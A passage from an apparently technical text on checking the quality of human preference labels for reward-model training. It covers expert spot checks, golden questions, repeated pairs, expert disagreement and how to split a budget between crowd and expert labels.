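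Crowd workers can disagree with experts even when they have all the information they need. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (Haldar, Cho and colleagues, 2026) examines 1,600 news summaries that five crowd workers and three experts had rated on coherence, factual consistency, fluency and relevance. The experts treated these as separate qualities, but the crowd barely distinguished between them. On fluency, agreement between the two groups was −0.39 on a scale where 0 is chance. Some of this disagreement may come from using the rating scale differently, which would matter less in a choice between two answers. But if workers score factual consistency by their general impression of a summary, averaging five scores measures that impression more precisely and does little to measure factual consistency.

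## Expert spot checks: how many are needed and what they reveal

Only labels from outside a crowd can reveal mistakes that most of the crowd shares. Suppose 100 workers have labelled 10,000 preference pairs, 1,000 of the labels are wrong, and experts relabel a random 400 pairs. These 400 labels are enough to estimate the error rate to within about three percentage points, but far too few to judge individual workers, because they cover only about four labels from each.

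Correcting the 40 or so errors found in the spot check would lower the error rate only from 10% to 9.6%, at a cost of $27,000 if each check costs the lawyers' effective price of $67. Checking only pairs with split votes would probably find more errors for the same money, but the share of errors among those pairs is not the error rate of the whole batch. In *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024) recommend using a random sample to estimate the batch's error rate.

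### Estimating the error rate of a batch

If experts find 10 errors in 100 random checks, the best estimate of the error rate is 10%, but another 100 checks might turn up 6 errors or 15. The usual margin for this kind of chance, at 95% confidence, is

$$\text{margin} = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{e(1-e)}{n}}$$

where $e$ is the share of errors in the sample and $n$ is the number of checks. Here it comes to about 6 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 4% and 16%. Halving the margin takes four times as many checks.

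| Random checks | Margin if 5% are wrong | Margin if 10% are wrong | Cost at $67 a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.3 points | 5.9 points | $6,700 |
| 200 | 3.0 points | 4.2 points | $13,300 |
| 400 | 2.1 points | 2.9 points | $26,700 |
| 900 | 1.4 points | 2.0 points | $60,000 |

Klie and colleagues get slightly smaller margins because they assume a batch of only 1,000 labels. For example, 100 checks cover a tenth of that batch and give a margin of 5.5 percentage points at a 10% error rate. In large batches, the batch size hardly affects the margin, so 400 checks give nearly the same margin for a million labels as for 100,000.

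The formula is unreliable when errors are rare, and it gives a margin of zero when the sample contains none. Klie and colleagues therefore use an exact calculation, which is simple in this case. If 1% of the labels were wrong, the chance of 300 correct ones in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So 300 checks without an error show, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below about 1%. Checks on preference pairs are unlikely to find no errors, though, because an expert who errs on 5% of pairs would contradict about 15 of 300 correct labels.

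The margin of error covers only sampling chance, not the standard that the checkers apply. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) describes a dataset for relation classification, where labels state how two things named in a sentence are related. A check of 300 labels put the error rate at about 6.7%, but researchers who later inspected the whole dataset put it at 23.9%. A random sample of that size could differ from the full dataset by about three points by chance, but not by 17. The two groups of checkers probably had different ideas of what counts as an error. Only 18% of the papers on human-labelled data in the survey reported an error rate.

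The formula also assumes that one error doesn't make another more likely. OpenAI's labellers for InstructGPT ranked up to nine answers at once, and a labeller who mistakenly puts one good answer last can get eight pairs wrong. Checking 360 pairs from ten rankings is therefore much less informative than checking one pair from each of 360 rankings. Klie and colleagues similarly advise sampling whole sentences when the labels apply to parts of a sentence.

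### Passing or failing a batch

Often a developer only needs to know whether a batch of labels is good enough to use, and acceptance sampling is a way to find out with fewer checks. The developer chooses an acceptable error rate and a higher, unacceptable one, then decides how often a good batch may fail and how often a bad batch may pass.

Suppose a 10% error rate is acceptable and a 20% error rate is not. An expert could check 100 labels from each batch and accept the batch if at most 15 are wrong. A batch with a 10% error rate would then pass 96% of the time, and one with a 20% error rate would pass 13% of the time.

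Experts can usually stop sooner if they keep a running score, starting at 1. A wrong label is twice as likely in the bad batch as in the good one (20% against 10%), so each one doubles the score. A correct label is slightly less likely in the bad batch (80% against 90%), so each one multiplies the score by 0.89. The batch fails if the score reaches 18 and passes if the score falls to 0.105. These limits keep the risk of failing a good batch to about 5% and of passing a bad one to about 10%. A batch passes if the first 20 labels checked are all correct, and fails if the first five are all wrong.

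| True error rate | Chance of passing, 100 fixed checks | Approximate average number of checks with a running score |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Over 99.9% | 30 |
| 10% | 96% | 55 |
| 15% | 57% | 90 |
| 20% | 13% | 60 |
| 30% | Under 0.1% | 25 |

Batches between the two limits need the most checks, and a few could need far more than 100. Klie and colleagues therefore stop checking when they reach the size of the fixed sample, and apply its pass mark.

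They simulated these plans on two public datasets with known errors, treating a 2% error rate as acceptable and 5% as unacceptable. On film reviews with 2.0% wrong labels, the running score needed 155 checks on average and the fixed plan 305. Estimating the error rate to within two percentage points would have taken 260 to 501 checks, depending on the error rate the developer assumed beforehand. On a dataset with 6.4% wrong labels, the running score needed 98 checks and the fixed plan 278.

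Stopping the checks early gives only a rough estimate of the crowd's error rate. After 20 correct labels in a row, the rate could still be as high as 14%. A developer who wants to report the rate, or compare this month's crowd with last month's, has to check more labels.

### Checks by subject

Crowd labels, like machine labels, need separate checks for each subject. Suppose 80% of the pairs are general questions with 5% wrong labels, 15% are legal questions with 20% wrong, and 5% are tax questions with 40% wrong. Overall, 9% of the labels are wrong. A random sample of 300 pairs would include only about 15 tax questions. A stratified sample can include more because it sets the number of checks for each subject in advance.

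| | Margin with 300 random checks | Margin with 100 checks per subject |
|---|---|---|
| General questions | 2.8 points | 4.3 points |
| Legal questions | 12 points | 8 points |
| Tax questions | 25 points | 10 points |
| All pairs | 3.2 points | 3.6 points |

The equal split gives up little precision overall and clearly shows that the tax labels need an expert. But the developer has to weight each subject's rate by its share of the pairs. A plain average of the three rates would be 22%, more than twice the true figure.

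The same principle lets experts concentrate on doubtful pairs without distorting the estimate. If a pair with a split vote has a 20% chance of a check and a pair with a unanimous vote has a 5% chance, each error found counts as five in the first group and as 20 in the second. *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Brawand, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) builds on this idea with a method that draws reference labels in proportion to the uncertainty left by cheap predictions, then reweights the results to keep the estimate unbiased. Every pair must have some chance of selection, or the estimate will again miss the confident mistakes.

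### Correcting an estimate without correcting the labels

Developers can also use expert checks to correct a figure calculated from cheap labels. Suppose a developer has crowd labels for 10,000 pairs and wants to know how often a new model's answers beat the old model's. Experts check a random 400 pairs. On those, the crowd prefers the new model 61% of the time and the experts 52%, so the crowd overstates the new model's win rate by nine percentage points. On the 9,600 unchecked pairs, the crowd prefers the new model 60% of the time. Subtracting the nine points gives a corrected estimate of 51%.

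Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives the general formula:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\lambda}{U}\sum_{\text{unchecked}} g_j \;+\; \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\text{checked}} \big(z_j - \lambda g_j\big)$$

In the example, $g_j$ is 1 if the crowd prefers the new model on pair $j$ and 0 otherwise, $z_j$ is the same for the expert, and $U$ and $L$ are the numbers of unchecked and checked pairs. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the crowd labels count. With $\lambda = 1$ the formula gives the 51% above, and with $\lambda = 0$ it ignores the crowd and gives the experts' 52%. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed $\lambda$, however biased the crowd is.

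Adding crowd labels makes the estimate more precise. If the crowd and the experts disagree on 15% of pairs, the corrected estimate has a margin of about 3.8 points, compared with 4.9 for the 400 expert labels alone. Matching that precision with only expert labels would take about 660 of them. The saving depends on how well the crowd labels predict the experts'. According to *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), if the cheap labels are uninformative, you need as many reference labels as you would without them. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that using the same labels to train the prediction model and to correct its estimate makes the model's errors look smaller than they are, so the margin comes out too narrow.

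This could lower the cost of testing a reward model, since a test needs only an overall accuracy, but it doesn't help with training. The developer now knows that the crowd favours the new model too often, but not on which pairs, so a reward model trained on the 10,000 labels would still learn the crowd's preference.

### Checking workers one by one

Judging individual workers requires a separate sample of expert-labelled pairs for each one. Suppose a careful worker matches the expert on 80% of pairs and someone who clicks at random matches on 50%. With four checks per worker and a pass mark of three, 18% of careful workers would fail and 31% of random clickers would pass. With 20 checks and a pass mark of 14, those rates would fall to 9% and 6%. Checking 100 workers this way would take 2,000 expert labels and cost about $133,000.

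Most careless workers are harder to spot than that. Someone who guesses on one pair in five and is careful on the rest would match the expert on 74% of pairs, compared with 80% for someone who is always careful. Telling the two apart, with a 5% risk of error in either direction, takes about 530 expert checks per worker.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, reached a similar figure on real data. They calculated the fewest checks that could distinguish fully attentive workers from partly attentive ones on four public preference datasets. Three datasets needed about 100 to 500 checks per worker, because most of their pairs are close and even attentive people disagree on them. The fourth needed far fewer because most of its pairs are clear. These numbers are optimistic, since the calculation assumes the checker knows how likely people are to prefer each answer. Liu and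 colleagues point out that if a company can afford to check a few hundred of the 1,000 labels a worker produces in a week, it could have the experts do the labelling instead.

### Golden questions

Golden questions are cheaper because one expert label can test every worker. Thirty of them cost about $2,000 at $67 each, whether the crowd has ten workers or 1,000. If the answers are obvious, ten questions with a pass mark of nine distinguish careful workers from random clickers well. A worker who gets 98% of such questions right passes 98% of the time, and a random clicker passes only 1% of the time. But a worker who guesses on one pair in five would still pass 67% of the time.

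Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, give two criteria for choosing golden questions. The answer should be highly certain, so that a wrong choice indicates carelessness rather than a different opinion. The question should also look like the worker's other tasks, because workers who recognise a test can save their effort for it. The candidates are the pairs on which an existing reward model is most confident. On most of six public datasets, the model's preference matched the recorded label for over 90% of the pairs in the top tenth by confidence. They suggest using a few tens of questions, up to about 100, with experts making the final selection.

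They tested the second criterion on 90 workers from the crowdsourcing platform Prolific. Each worker chose the safer answer in nine pairs, two of them golden, and earned a bonus of half the base pay for getting both golden pairs right. For half of the workers, the golden pairs included an instruction to select a particular answer. The table shows accuracy on the other seven pairs.

| Golden questions | Workers who got both right | Workers who got at least one wrong | Difference |
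|---|---|---|---|
| Looked like the other tasks | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Contained an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The realistic questions separated good workers from poor ones slightly better, by four points. But with 45 workers in each group and seven answers per worker, that advantage could easily be chance.

Golden questions that meet the first criterion have obvious answers, so they measure attention but not the knowledge that a specialist subject also requires. A conscientious worker with no medical training would pass every such question and could still prefer a fluent answer with a dangerous dose. This experiment could not detect that problem because the other seven pairs also had clear answers. The researchers had kept only pairs on which a reward model gave the recorded label a probability above 90%, so the results show that people who are careful on some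 easy pairs are careful on others.

A developer can test labellers' knowledge by adding pairs that look about equally good to a layperson but on which several experts have agreed, such as two similar answers, one of which gives the wrong dose. These pairs meet the criterion of certainty, but only for people who know the subject. Developers can't find them using a reward model's confidence, so experts have to write or select them.

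*Play Favorites* (2025), a study of bias in language models that grade answers, combined golden questions with a random sample. Three trained annotators scored each answer. The golden questions were answers the researchers had deliberately made worse in one respect. Annotators who repeatedly failed them left the project, and their work was redone. A more expert team separately labelled a random sample of 210 answers, enough to estimate an error rate of 10% to within about four percentage points.

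### When workers respond to the test

Workers who know that a bonus depends on golden questions can adjust how hard they try. Economists study this with a principal–agent model, in which one party (here the company) pays another (the worker) for effort it cannot see. The company sets a pass mark and a bonus, and the worker then chooses the level of effort that best balances the work involved against the chance of earning the bonus.

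If the level of care were fixed, the chance of misjudging a worker would fall exponentially with the number of test questions $n$. A careful worker who fails a 25-question test 10% of the time would fail a 100-question test roughly 0.01% of the time.

When workers respond, the gain is much smaller. A longer test measures care more precisely, so a worker can relax to just above the pass mark and still expect to pass. To keep workers at the level of care it wants, the company has to move the pass mark closer to that level as the test gets longer. Workers who do exactly what the company wants are then always near enough to the mark to fail sometimes. Liu and colleagues prove that, even with the best choice of pass mark and bonus, their chance of missing the bonus shrinks only in proportion to

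$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n\log n}}$$

If 10% of good workers miss the bonus with 25 questions, using 100 would cut that to about 4%, not to 0.01%. The result doesn't show how often the test catches careless workers.

These failures cost the company money, because workers who dislike risk want higher pay to accept an uncertain bonus. Paying in proportion to the share of golden questions answered correctly reduces the problem. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues show that the company's loss from not seeing the worker's effort then falls in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of golden questions, and that no other payment rule improves on that rate. Quadrupling $n$ cuts the loss to 25% of its former size, compared with about 42% under a pass mark. However, proportional pay gives the company less control over the minimum level of care a worker chooses.

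### Asking the same worker twice

Another way to measure attention needs no expert at all. In self-consistency monitoring, the developer puts some pairs into a worker's tasks twice and counts how often the worker makes the same choice. Liu and colleagues model this in the same way as expert checks. A worker pays attention to a share $\eta$ of the pairs and guesses on the rest, which gives

$$P(\text{match}) = \frac{1 + c\,\eta}{2}$$

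where $c$ measures how informative the check is. A guesser matches half the time under either method. If an attentive worker matches the expert on 80% of pairs, $c$ is 0.6. If the worker repeats their own choice on 95% of pairs, $c$ is 0.9. The table shows how many checks it takes to tell a fully attentive worker from one who guesses on a fifth of the pairs, with a 5% risk of error either way.

| Check | Matches if always attentive | Matches if guessing on a fifth | Checks needed |
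|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's label | 80% | 74% | About 530 |
| Repeated pair, stable choices | 95% | 86% | About 110 |
| Repeated pair, unstable choices | 68% | 64% | About 1,900 |

Repetition therefore works better than expert checks when attentive workers agree with themselves more often than with the expert. Liu and colleagues consider this the normal case for preferences, and that may well be true for matters of taste. But they assumed, rather than measured, that attentive workers rarely change their minds.

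The last row uses a figure measured for *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, in which ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices and preferred the same answer in only 68.0%. Choices first rated "slightly better" were so unstable that the researchers used only "much better" choices to test models. If those ten people were paying attention, repeated pairs of that kind would be a worse test of workers than expert checks, although each would still cost much less.

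Other judgements are more consistent when repeated. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two answers were on a five-point scale, and every repeated rating was within one point of the first. The researchers repeated the ratings after a long delay and swapped the order of the answers. Both precautions also matter for preference pairs, because workers may remember a recent choice, and someone who always clicks the left-hand answer would look perfectly consistent if the order stayed the same.

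Repeating pairs cannot detect a mistake that a worker makes every time. Someone who always picks the longer answer would make the same choice on every repeated pair, and so look more consistent than a careful worker. A lazy worker who knows about the repeats could easily pass by using this rule. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, describe how a worker can make this kind of mistake in good faith, by consistently taking "helpful" to mean "informative" when the developer meant something else. They recommend other tools for detecting this, such as interviewing workers about how they understand the criteria.

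Removing inconsistent workers can also change the majority label. When Ghafouri and colleagues filtered out the least consistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. The inconsistent annotators had leaned in one direction, so their answers would not cancel out in a vote. The experiment does not show which verdicts were right, so a developer who filters this heavily should have experts check some of the flipped labels.

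### Whether a cheaper labeller can replace an expert

A spot check can also help a developer decide who should label the remaining pairs. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a procedure for deciding whether a language model can take the place of a human annotator. It needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 items that they have all labelled:

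1. Leave out one annotator. On each item, see whether the model or the absent annotator agrees with more of the others.
2. Calculate $\rho_f$, the share of items on which the model does at least as well, and $\rho_h$, the share on which the annotator does at least as well. Ties count for both.
3. Test whether $\rho_f > \rho_h - \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is an allowance for the model's lower cost.
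4. Repeat this for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Suppose three doctors label 100 pairs. With the first doctor left out, the model ties with that doctor on 70 pairs, does better on 12 and does worse on 18, so $\rho_f$ is 0.82 and $\rho_h$ is 0.88. The model wins clearly with the recommended allowance of 0.2 for experts, even though the doctor did better more often, but it would lose with no allowance.

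The verdict therefore depends heavily on $\varepsilon$. Calderon and colleagues recommend 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers, because replacing an expert saves more. They found that almost every model passed on almost every dataset when $\varepsilon$ was above 0.3, and almost all failed when it was below 0.05. A value of 0.2 may suit a research project that needs rough labels, but it is hard to defend for medical pairs, where experts cost more but mistakes also do more harm. Calderon and colleagues accept that developers may choose a stricter value.

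On nine of ten datasets, at least one of six models passed with some form of prompting. All six failed on MT-Bench, the dataset most similar to preference labelling. Its experts chose the better of two conversations with a chatbot, and the best model, GPT-4o, agreed with their majority on 68% of items. This result is weak evidence about the models of late 2026, which are far stronger. The test was also weak because only about two experts had labelled each item, so leaving one out usually left a single person to compare with.

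Calderon and colleagues describe a simpler version of their test for developers who can afford only one expert. The expert and several non-experts label the same small set of pairs, and the test compares how often the model and each non-expert match the expert. A pass means the model is a reasonable substitute for a crowd worker at the chosen allowance, but not that either is accurate enough to use. For example, if the model matches the expert on 62% of drug-interaction pairs and the workers match on 55%, the model could pass even though it disagrees with the expert on 38% of the pairs.

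The comparison also uses individual workers, while a developer would normally use their combined vote. Treating the majority vote as one more non-expert would make the test fairer to the crowd without requiring more expert labels.

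## When experts disagree

Experts often contradict each other. In *JUDGMENTBENCH*, a lawyer's preference matched the majority choice of the other lawyers only 66.2% of the time. This is a problem for both selecting pairs by uncertainty and spot-checking a crowd, because both methods treat an expert's label as correct. The cause of the disagreement determines whether a developer should buy more labels, rewrite the instructions or hire better judges.

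### Four causes of disagreement

| Cause | Example | More labels | Clearer instructions | More skilled judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A slip | A judge overlooks a wrong method in a long answer | Help, if most judges notice it | Help a little | Help |
| A vague instruction | Judges differ on whether a trivial doubt makes an answer wrong | Only show the most common reading | Help | Help little |
| Answers of equal worth | Two equally good comic recipes | Only confirm the tie | Help only by allowing ties | Don't help |
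| Different values | Psychiatrists differ on what a chatbot owes a patient | Only measure the split | Settle it only by taking a side | Don't help |

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined disagreements in two general-purpose preference datasets. In one case, an answer to a number theory problem proposed the Sieve of Eratosthenes, which finds prime numbers and does not solve that problem, an error a judge can easily miss. But errors contributed to only 14% of the disagreements in one dataset and 24% in the other, while differing tastes in length contributed to 38% and 44%. Most of the prompts needed no specialist knowledge, so missed errors may be more common in medicine or law.

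The same datasets contain pairs of answers that are about equally good, such as two recipes for refried beans in the style of the nonsense poem "Jabberwocky". Letting annotators declare a tie helps, but some use the option much more than others. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgements, some annotators never called a tie and one did so in 25.7% of comparisons. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) allowed no ties, to make annotators look harder for differences. When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. Many apparent ties are therefore real preferences, but forced choices on the other pairs are close to random.

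Well-qualified people can still differ in their values after training together. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot answers to invented mental health prompts, after a 90-minute practice session with the rating scales. Among other qualities, they rated whether each answer made the limits of an AI clear. One psychiatrist gave 92% of the answers 2 out of 5, because hardly any reminded the user that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. Another gave scores of 3 to 5, and thought it enough for an answer to suggest professional help without claiming to be therapy.

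Across all eight qualities, only about 27% of the variation in ratings came from differences between the answers. That low share probably overstates how often the psychiatrists would disagree on a preference pair, because a strict judge and a lenient one can still prefer the same answer. But their interviews suggest they would sometimes disagree. One put avoiding harm first, while another worried that a safe but cold answer would make someone in distress close the chat. A written rule could make their labels agree, but by writing it the developer would be choosing between two defensible approaches to treatment.

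### What clearer instructions achieved

When experts disagree because of the instructions, rewriting them can be cheaper than buying more labels. *Multimodal RewardBench* tests reward models on prompts that combine text and images. Three experts judged each answer that had no ready-made label. In pilot rounds, Yasunaga and colleagues noticed that some experts objected to details nobody could settle, such as whether the liquid on a garage floor in a photo was water or oil.

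The team told the experts to look for major errors and major omissions. Doubts about the puddle no longer counted against an answer, but a caption that read only "this is a photo of a person" was now faulted for what it omitted, even though it contained no error. All three experts then agreed on 75% of correctness judgements, up from 61%, and 75% of comparisons had no disagreement, up from 63%.

If each answer has one correct verdict and experts make mistakes independently, three experts who are each right with probability $p$ all agree with probability $p^3 + (1-p)^3$. Agreement of 61% then implies that each expert is right about 85% of the time, and agreement of 75% implies about 91%. Under these assumptions, the new instructions would have removed about two-fifths of the individual mistakes.

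Some of the gain may come from practice in the pilot rounds. Experts who ignore small errors will also agree more often, even if they are no better at finding large ones. The team also discarded comparisons that most experts called a tie or on which all three gave different verdicts, so the benchmark tests reward models only on pairs where most experts preferred the same response.

### How selection by uncertainty goes wrong

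Gruber, Alber and colleagues (2025) point out in *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* that research on choosing what to label often assumes each item has one true label, which the annotator supplies without error. A contested pair breaks both assumptions. Suppose 60% of doctors prefer a cautious answer and 40% a direct one. A majority vote of three doctors would match the larger group's preference only 65% of the time. Raising that to 97% would take nearly 90 doctors, or about $1,200 at $13.33 a judgement. With a 90–10 split, three doctors would reach 97% for $40.

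A rule that selects pairs whose two responses have close predicted scores can keep choosing pairs on which experts disagree, although more labels show only which group of experts is larger. Rules such as BALD try to avoid this by separating ambiguity from model uncertainty. But when there are only a few conflicting labels, reward models trained on different samples of them may favour different responses, and a difference in experts' values then looks like a lack of data.

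Reward models can also fail to identify contested pairs. Zhang and colleagues tested whether small margins identify pairs on which annotators strongly disagree. Ordinary reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. Pairs that most annotators called ties did have smaller margins. Sending experts the pairs with the smallest margins would therefore tend to give them ties and miss many real conflicts. If the developer accepts machine labels for the skipped pairs, the data will record one group's preference as if everyone shared it.

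Training on every annotator's label instead of the majority vote made the reward model less confident about pairs on which annotators agreed, but no better at detecting contested pairs. Zhang and colleagues raised the detection score to about 0.6 by predicting a range for each reward instead of a single number, so that an answer some people love and others hate gets a wide range. That score is still too low to rely on.

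*ACTOR* (Wang and Plank, 2023) gave a model a separate output for each annotator and used these outputs to choose what to label. It matched the results of training on all the annotations while saving up to 70% of the labelling budget. The method needs enough labels from each person to learn how they judge, and these are difficult to get from a small panel of expensive experts.

### How a spot check goes wrong

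Suppose experts split evenly on 20% of pairs because their values differ, and agree on the rest. Crowd workers split the same way on the contested pairs and mislabel 5% of the others. An expert who checks a random sample will disagree with the crowd on half of the contested pairs (10% of all pairs) and find real mistakes on another 4%. The measured error rate will be 14%, although most of these "errors" are legitimate differences in values.

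With the earlier pass mark of at most 15 disagreements in 100 checks, this batch would fail about a third of the time. The developer might then pay experts to relabel it, replacing one set of defensible choices with another. Golden questions can do similar damage if their answers depend on values, because workers who hold a minority view fail them and are removed.

Having a second expert label the same sample would reveal the problem. In this example, the two experts would disagree on 10% of pairs, so the crowd's 14% is only slightly worse than the second expert's rate. The $67 price already covers three lawyers per pair, so a developer who pays it can make this comparison at no extra cost by keeping each lawyer's choice as well as the vote.

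Experts' written reasons can help separate mistakes from differences in values. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang and colleagues required a justification of 10 to 50 words with every choice. If a doctor writes that the dose is wrong, another doctor can check it, but if the complaint is that the answer is too blunt, there may be nothing to correct.

### What a kappa of 0.89 hides

For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, three to five specialists or general annotators scored each of the 40,476 pairs from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), without a zero. The team then processed the scores in four steps:

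1. Remove any pair for which someone said that neither answer was valid.
2. Keep the three scores that are closest together and discard the others as outliers.
3. Drop the pair if those three scores differ by more than two points.
4. Average the three scores and round the result. If it is zero, leave the pair out of reward model training.

On the data that passed these filters, weighted kappa was 0.89. Weighted kappa penalises large disagreements more than small ones, but the filters had already removed the large ones. If five people score a pair −3, −3, 1, 2 and 2, the procedure keeps 1, 2 and 2 and records that the second answer is better. It drops the scores of the two people who thought the first answer was much better, so the remaining scores look almost unanimous.

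A pair with five scores can never fail the third step, because at least three people must favour the same answer and their scores cannot be more than two points apart. Even random scores would look reliable after this filter. If three people scored every pair at random, 28% of the pairs would pass, with a weighted kappa of about 0.8.

Filtering greatly increased measured agreement in the earlier dataset. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang and colleagues measured a kappa of 0.489 on the raw scores. It rose to 0.843 after they kept the three closest scores and dropped large disagreements, and to 0.878 after they removed pairs whose scores averaged zero.

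Those filters dropped 10% of the pairs and then 22% of the rest, so about 70% reached training. If four lawyers had labelled each pair at $13.33 a judgement, a usable pair would have cost $76. *HelpSteer2* (2024), which collected ratings of individual answers, excluded about half of its annotations.

Filtering can still be worth the money, and reward models trained on *HelpSteer3-Preference* did very well on 2025 benchmarks. The risk of discarding a correct label is greater in specialist subjects, where the outlier may be the only annotator who noticed a dangerous dose. The dataset provides little evidence about such cases, because its annotators had to skip requests for medical, legal or financial advice. A developer who uses these filters should report the raw agreement and the share of pairs lost, and have an expert read some of the discarded labels.

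### Whose judgement should count

When experts disagree because their values differ, the developer has to decide whose judgement the labels are meant to represent. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators. They can extend the designers' own judgement to new cases, provide evidence about a fact or a community's views, or have the authority to decide how the system should behave. An expert's label deserves different weight as evidence about a fact than as evidence about a community's views.

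| What the labels represent | Coyne's example | Should an expert overrule the crowd? |
|---|---|---|
| The designers' judgement | Should the chatbot sound excited or neutral? | Only if the designers would defer to the expert |
| Evidence about a fact | Is this medication dose correct? | Usually, because the expert is more likely to be right |
| Evidence about a community's views | Is it offensive to repeat offensive words from popular music? | Not on professional knowledge alone |
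| The public's authority | Should the chatbot take a stance on who won the 2020 US election? | No |

OpenAI treated InstructGPT labels as an extension of its own judgement. Its researchers said they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and their screening counted against applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Anthropic's early work was closer to the evidence model, since the team mostly let workers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant.

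Even on a question of fact, an expert's label is only evidence. Suppose an expert is right 95% of the time and crowd workers 70%, and their mistakes are independent. The odds that the expert is right are 19 to 1. If four workers all disagree with the expert, their combined odds are about 30 to 1, so the crowd is more likely to be right. This calculation no longer holds if the workers share a misconception, as they might about a drug dose.

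An ordinary crowd has no special authority under the authority model either. Coyne argues that annotators gain authority only if they are a random or representative sample of the public and the developer has agreed to be bound by their decisions. Paid workers recruited through a platform usually meet neither condition.

One objection is that annotators cannot have authority over the company that hires them and writes their instructions. Coyne replies that governments also create the independent agencies that supervise them. The comparison is convincing only if the company gives up the power to overrule or remove annotators for their views. Another objection is that someone who judges whether an answer is harmful is reporting a belief, not making a decision. Coyne replies that there may be no independent fact that settles open questions, such as which answer a person prefers.

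Coyne recommends separate labelling processes for different qualities. For an answer about a drug interaction, pharmacists could judge the dose, the developer could set the tone, and a representative panel could decide how far the chatbot should go in giving medical advice. This would keep a pharmacist's taste in tone from counting as medical knowledge, but it would cost more, and someone would still have to decide how much each quality counts towards the final reward. Coyne acknowledges that difficulty but points out that labellers who give a single overall preference already weigh the qualities against each other, without stating the weights.

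Disagreements are harder to handle when people also disagree about whether the question is one of fact or of values. The psychiatrists' dispute over reminding users that they are talking to an AI is partly about what helps patients, though it looks like a difference in values. A clinical trial could test whether such reminders make people more likely to seek care. Until someone runs one, a developer who records either psychiatrist's choice as the correct label is taking a side on an open medical question.

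## Dividing one budget between cheap labels and expert labels

Even when experts agree on the better answer, a developer has to decide how to split the budget between their labels and cheaper ones. A useful starting point is an exchange rate, the number of cheap labels worth as much as one expert label.

### How many cheap labels equal one expert label

If the two answers in a pair are equally likely to be better, the uncertainty about the pair is 1 bit. A label that is right with probability $q$ removes at most $1 - H(q)$ bits, where $H$ is the binary entropy. That is 0.71 bits for an expert who is right 95% of the time and 0.19 bits for a crowd worker who is right 75% of the time. By this measure, one expert label is worth about 3.8 crowd labels, so a crowd label is better value if it costs less than about 26% of the price of an expert label.

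A result about training gives a similar rate. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, study a version of DPO that corrects for randomly reversed labels. They prove that the trained model's error is at most proportional to

$$\frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the label error rate, $d$ is the number of parameters to learn and $n$ is the number of labels. If 25% of the labels are wrong instead of 5%, it takes (0.9/0.5)², or 3.24, times as many labels to keep this bound the same. The break-even price is then 31% of the expert's.

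| Accuracy of the cheap label | Information | Break-even price, by information | Break-even price, by training bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.03 bits | 4% of the expert's | 5% |
| 70% | 0.12 bits | 17% | 20% |
| 75% | 0.19 bits | 26% | 31% |
| 80% | 0.28 bits | 39% | 44% |

Crowd votes often cost much less than this. If a crowd vote costs $0.50 and an expert label costs $15, a crowd that is right on only 59% of pairs would provide as much information per dollar as the expert.

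Both calculations assume that mistakes are independent and follow no pattern. Applying the exchange rate when this isn't true leads to the absurd conclusion that a free machine label that is right 80% of the time is always a better buy than an expert label. In practice, cheap labels can stop helping altogether, as *Skywork-Reward-V2* found when it added 12 million unchecked pairs.

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) compared the two kinds of mistake in simulations by reversing 10% to 40% of the labels, either at random or according to a feature unrelated to the true preference. Its training method gives less weight to labels that conflict strongly with the model's predictions. This removed just over half of the damage from random reversals, but only a little over a quarter when the reversals followed the feature. If crowd workers favour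 long answers, their labels will therefore be worth less than the table suggests.

The exchange rate also assumes that there are always new pairs to label. In *Clean or Annotate*, Chen, Yu and Bowman (2021) used 12,000 labels to label either 12,000 examples once each or 4,000 examples three times each. Labelling more examples once produced the better model on every task. A developer with only 4,000 pairs could not have used 12,000 labels that way.

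### How the best mix changes with the budget

Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, measured how the best mix of cheap and correct labels depends on the budget. They priced correct labels at $1 each and cheap ones at $0.10. The cheap labels came from a small language model, Qwen-1.5 0.5B. They trained a larger model, Llama-3 8B, on the cheap labels first and then on the correct ones. The tasks were classification problems, such as deciding whether an answer to a common-sense question was right.

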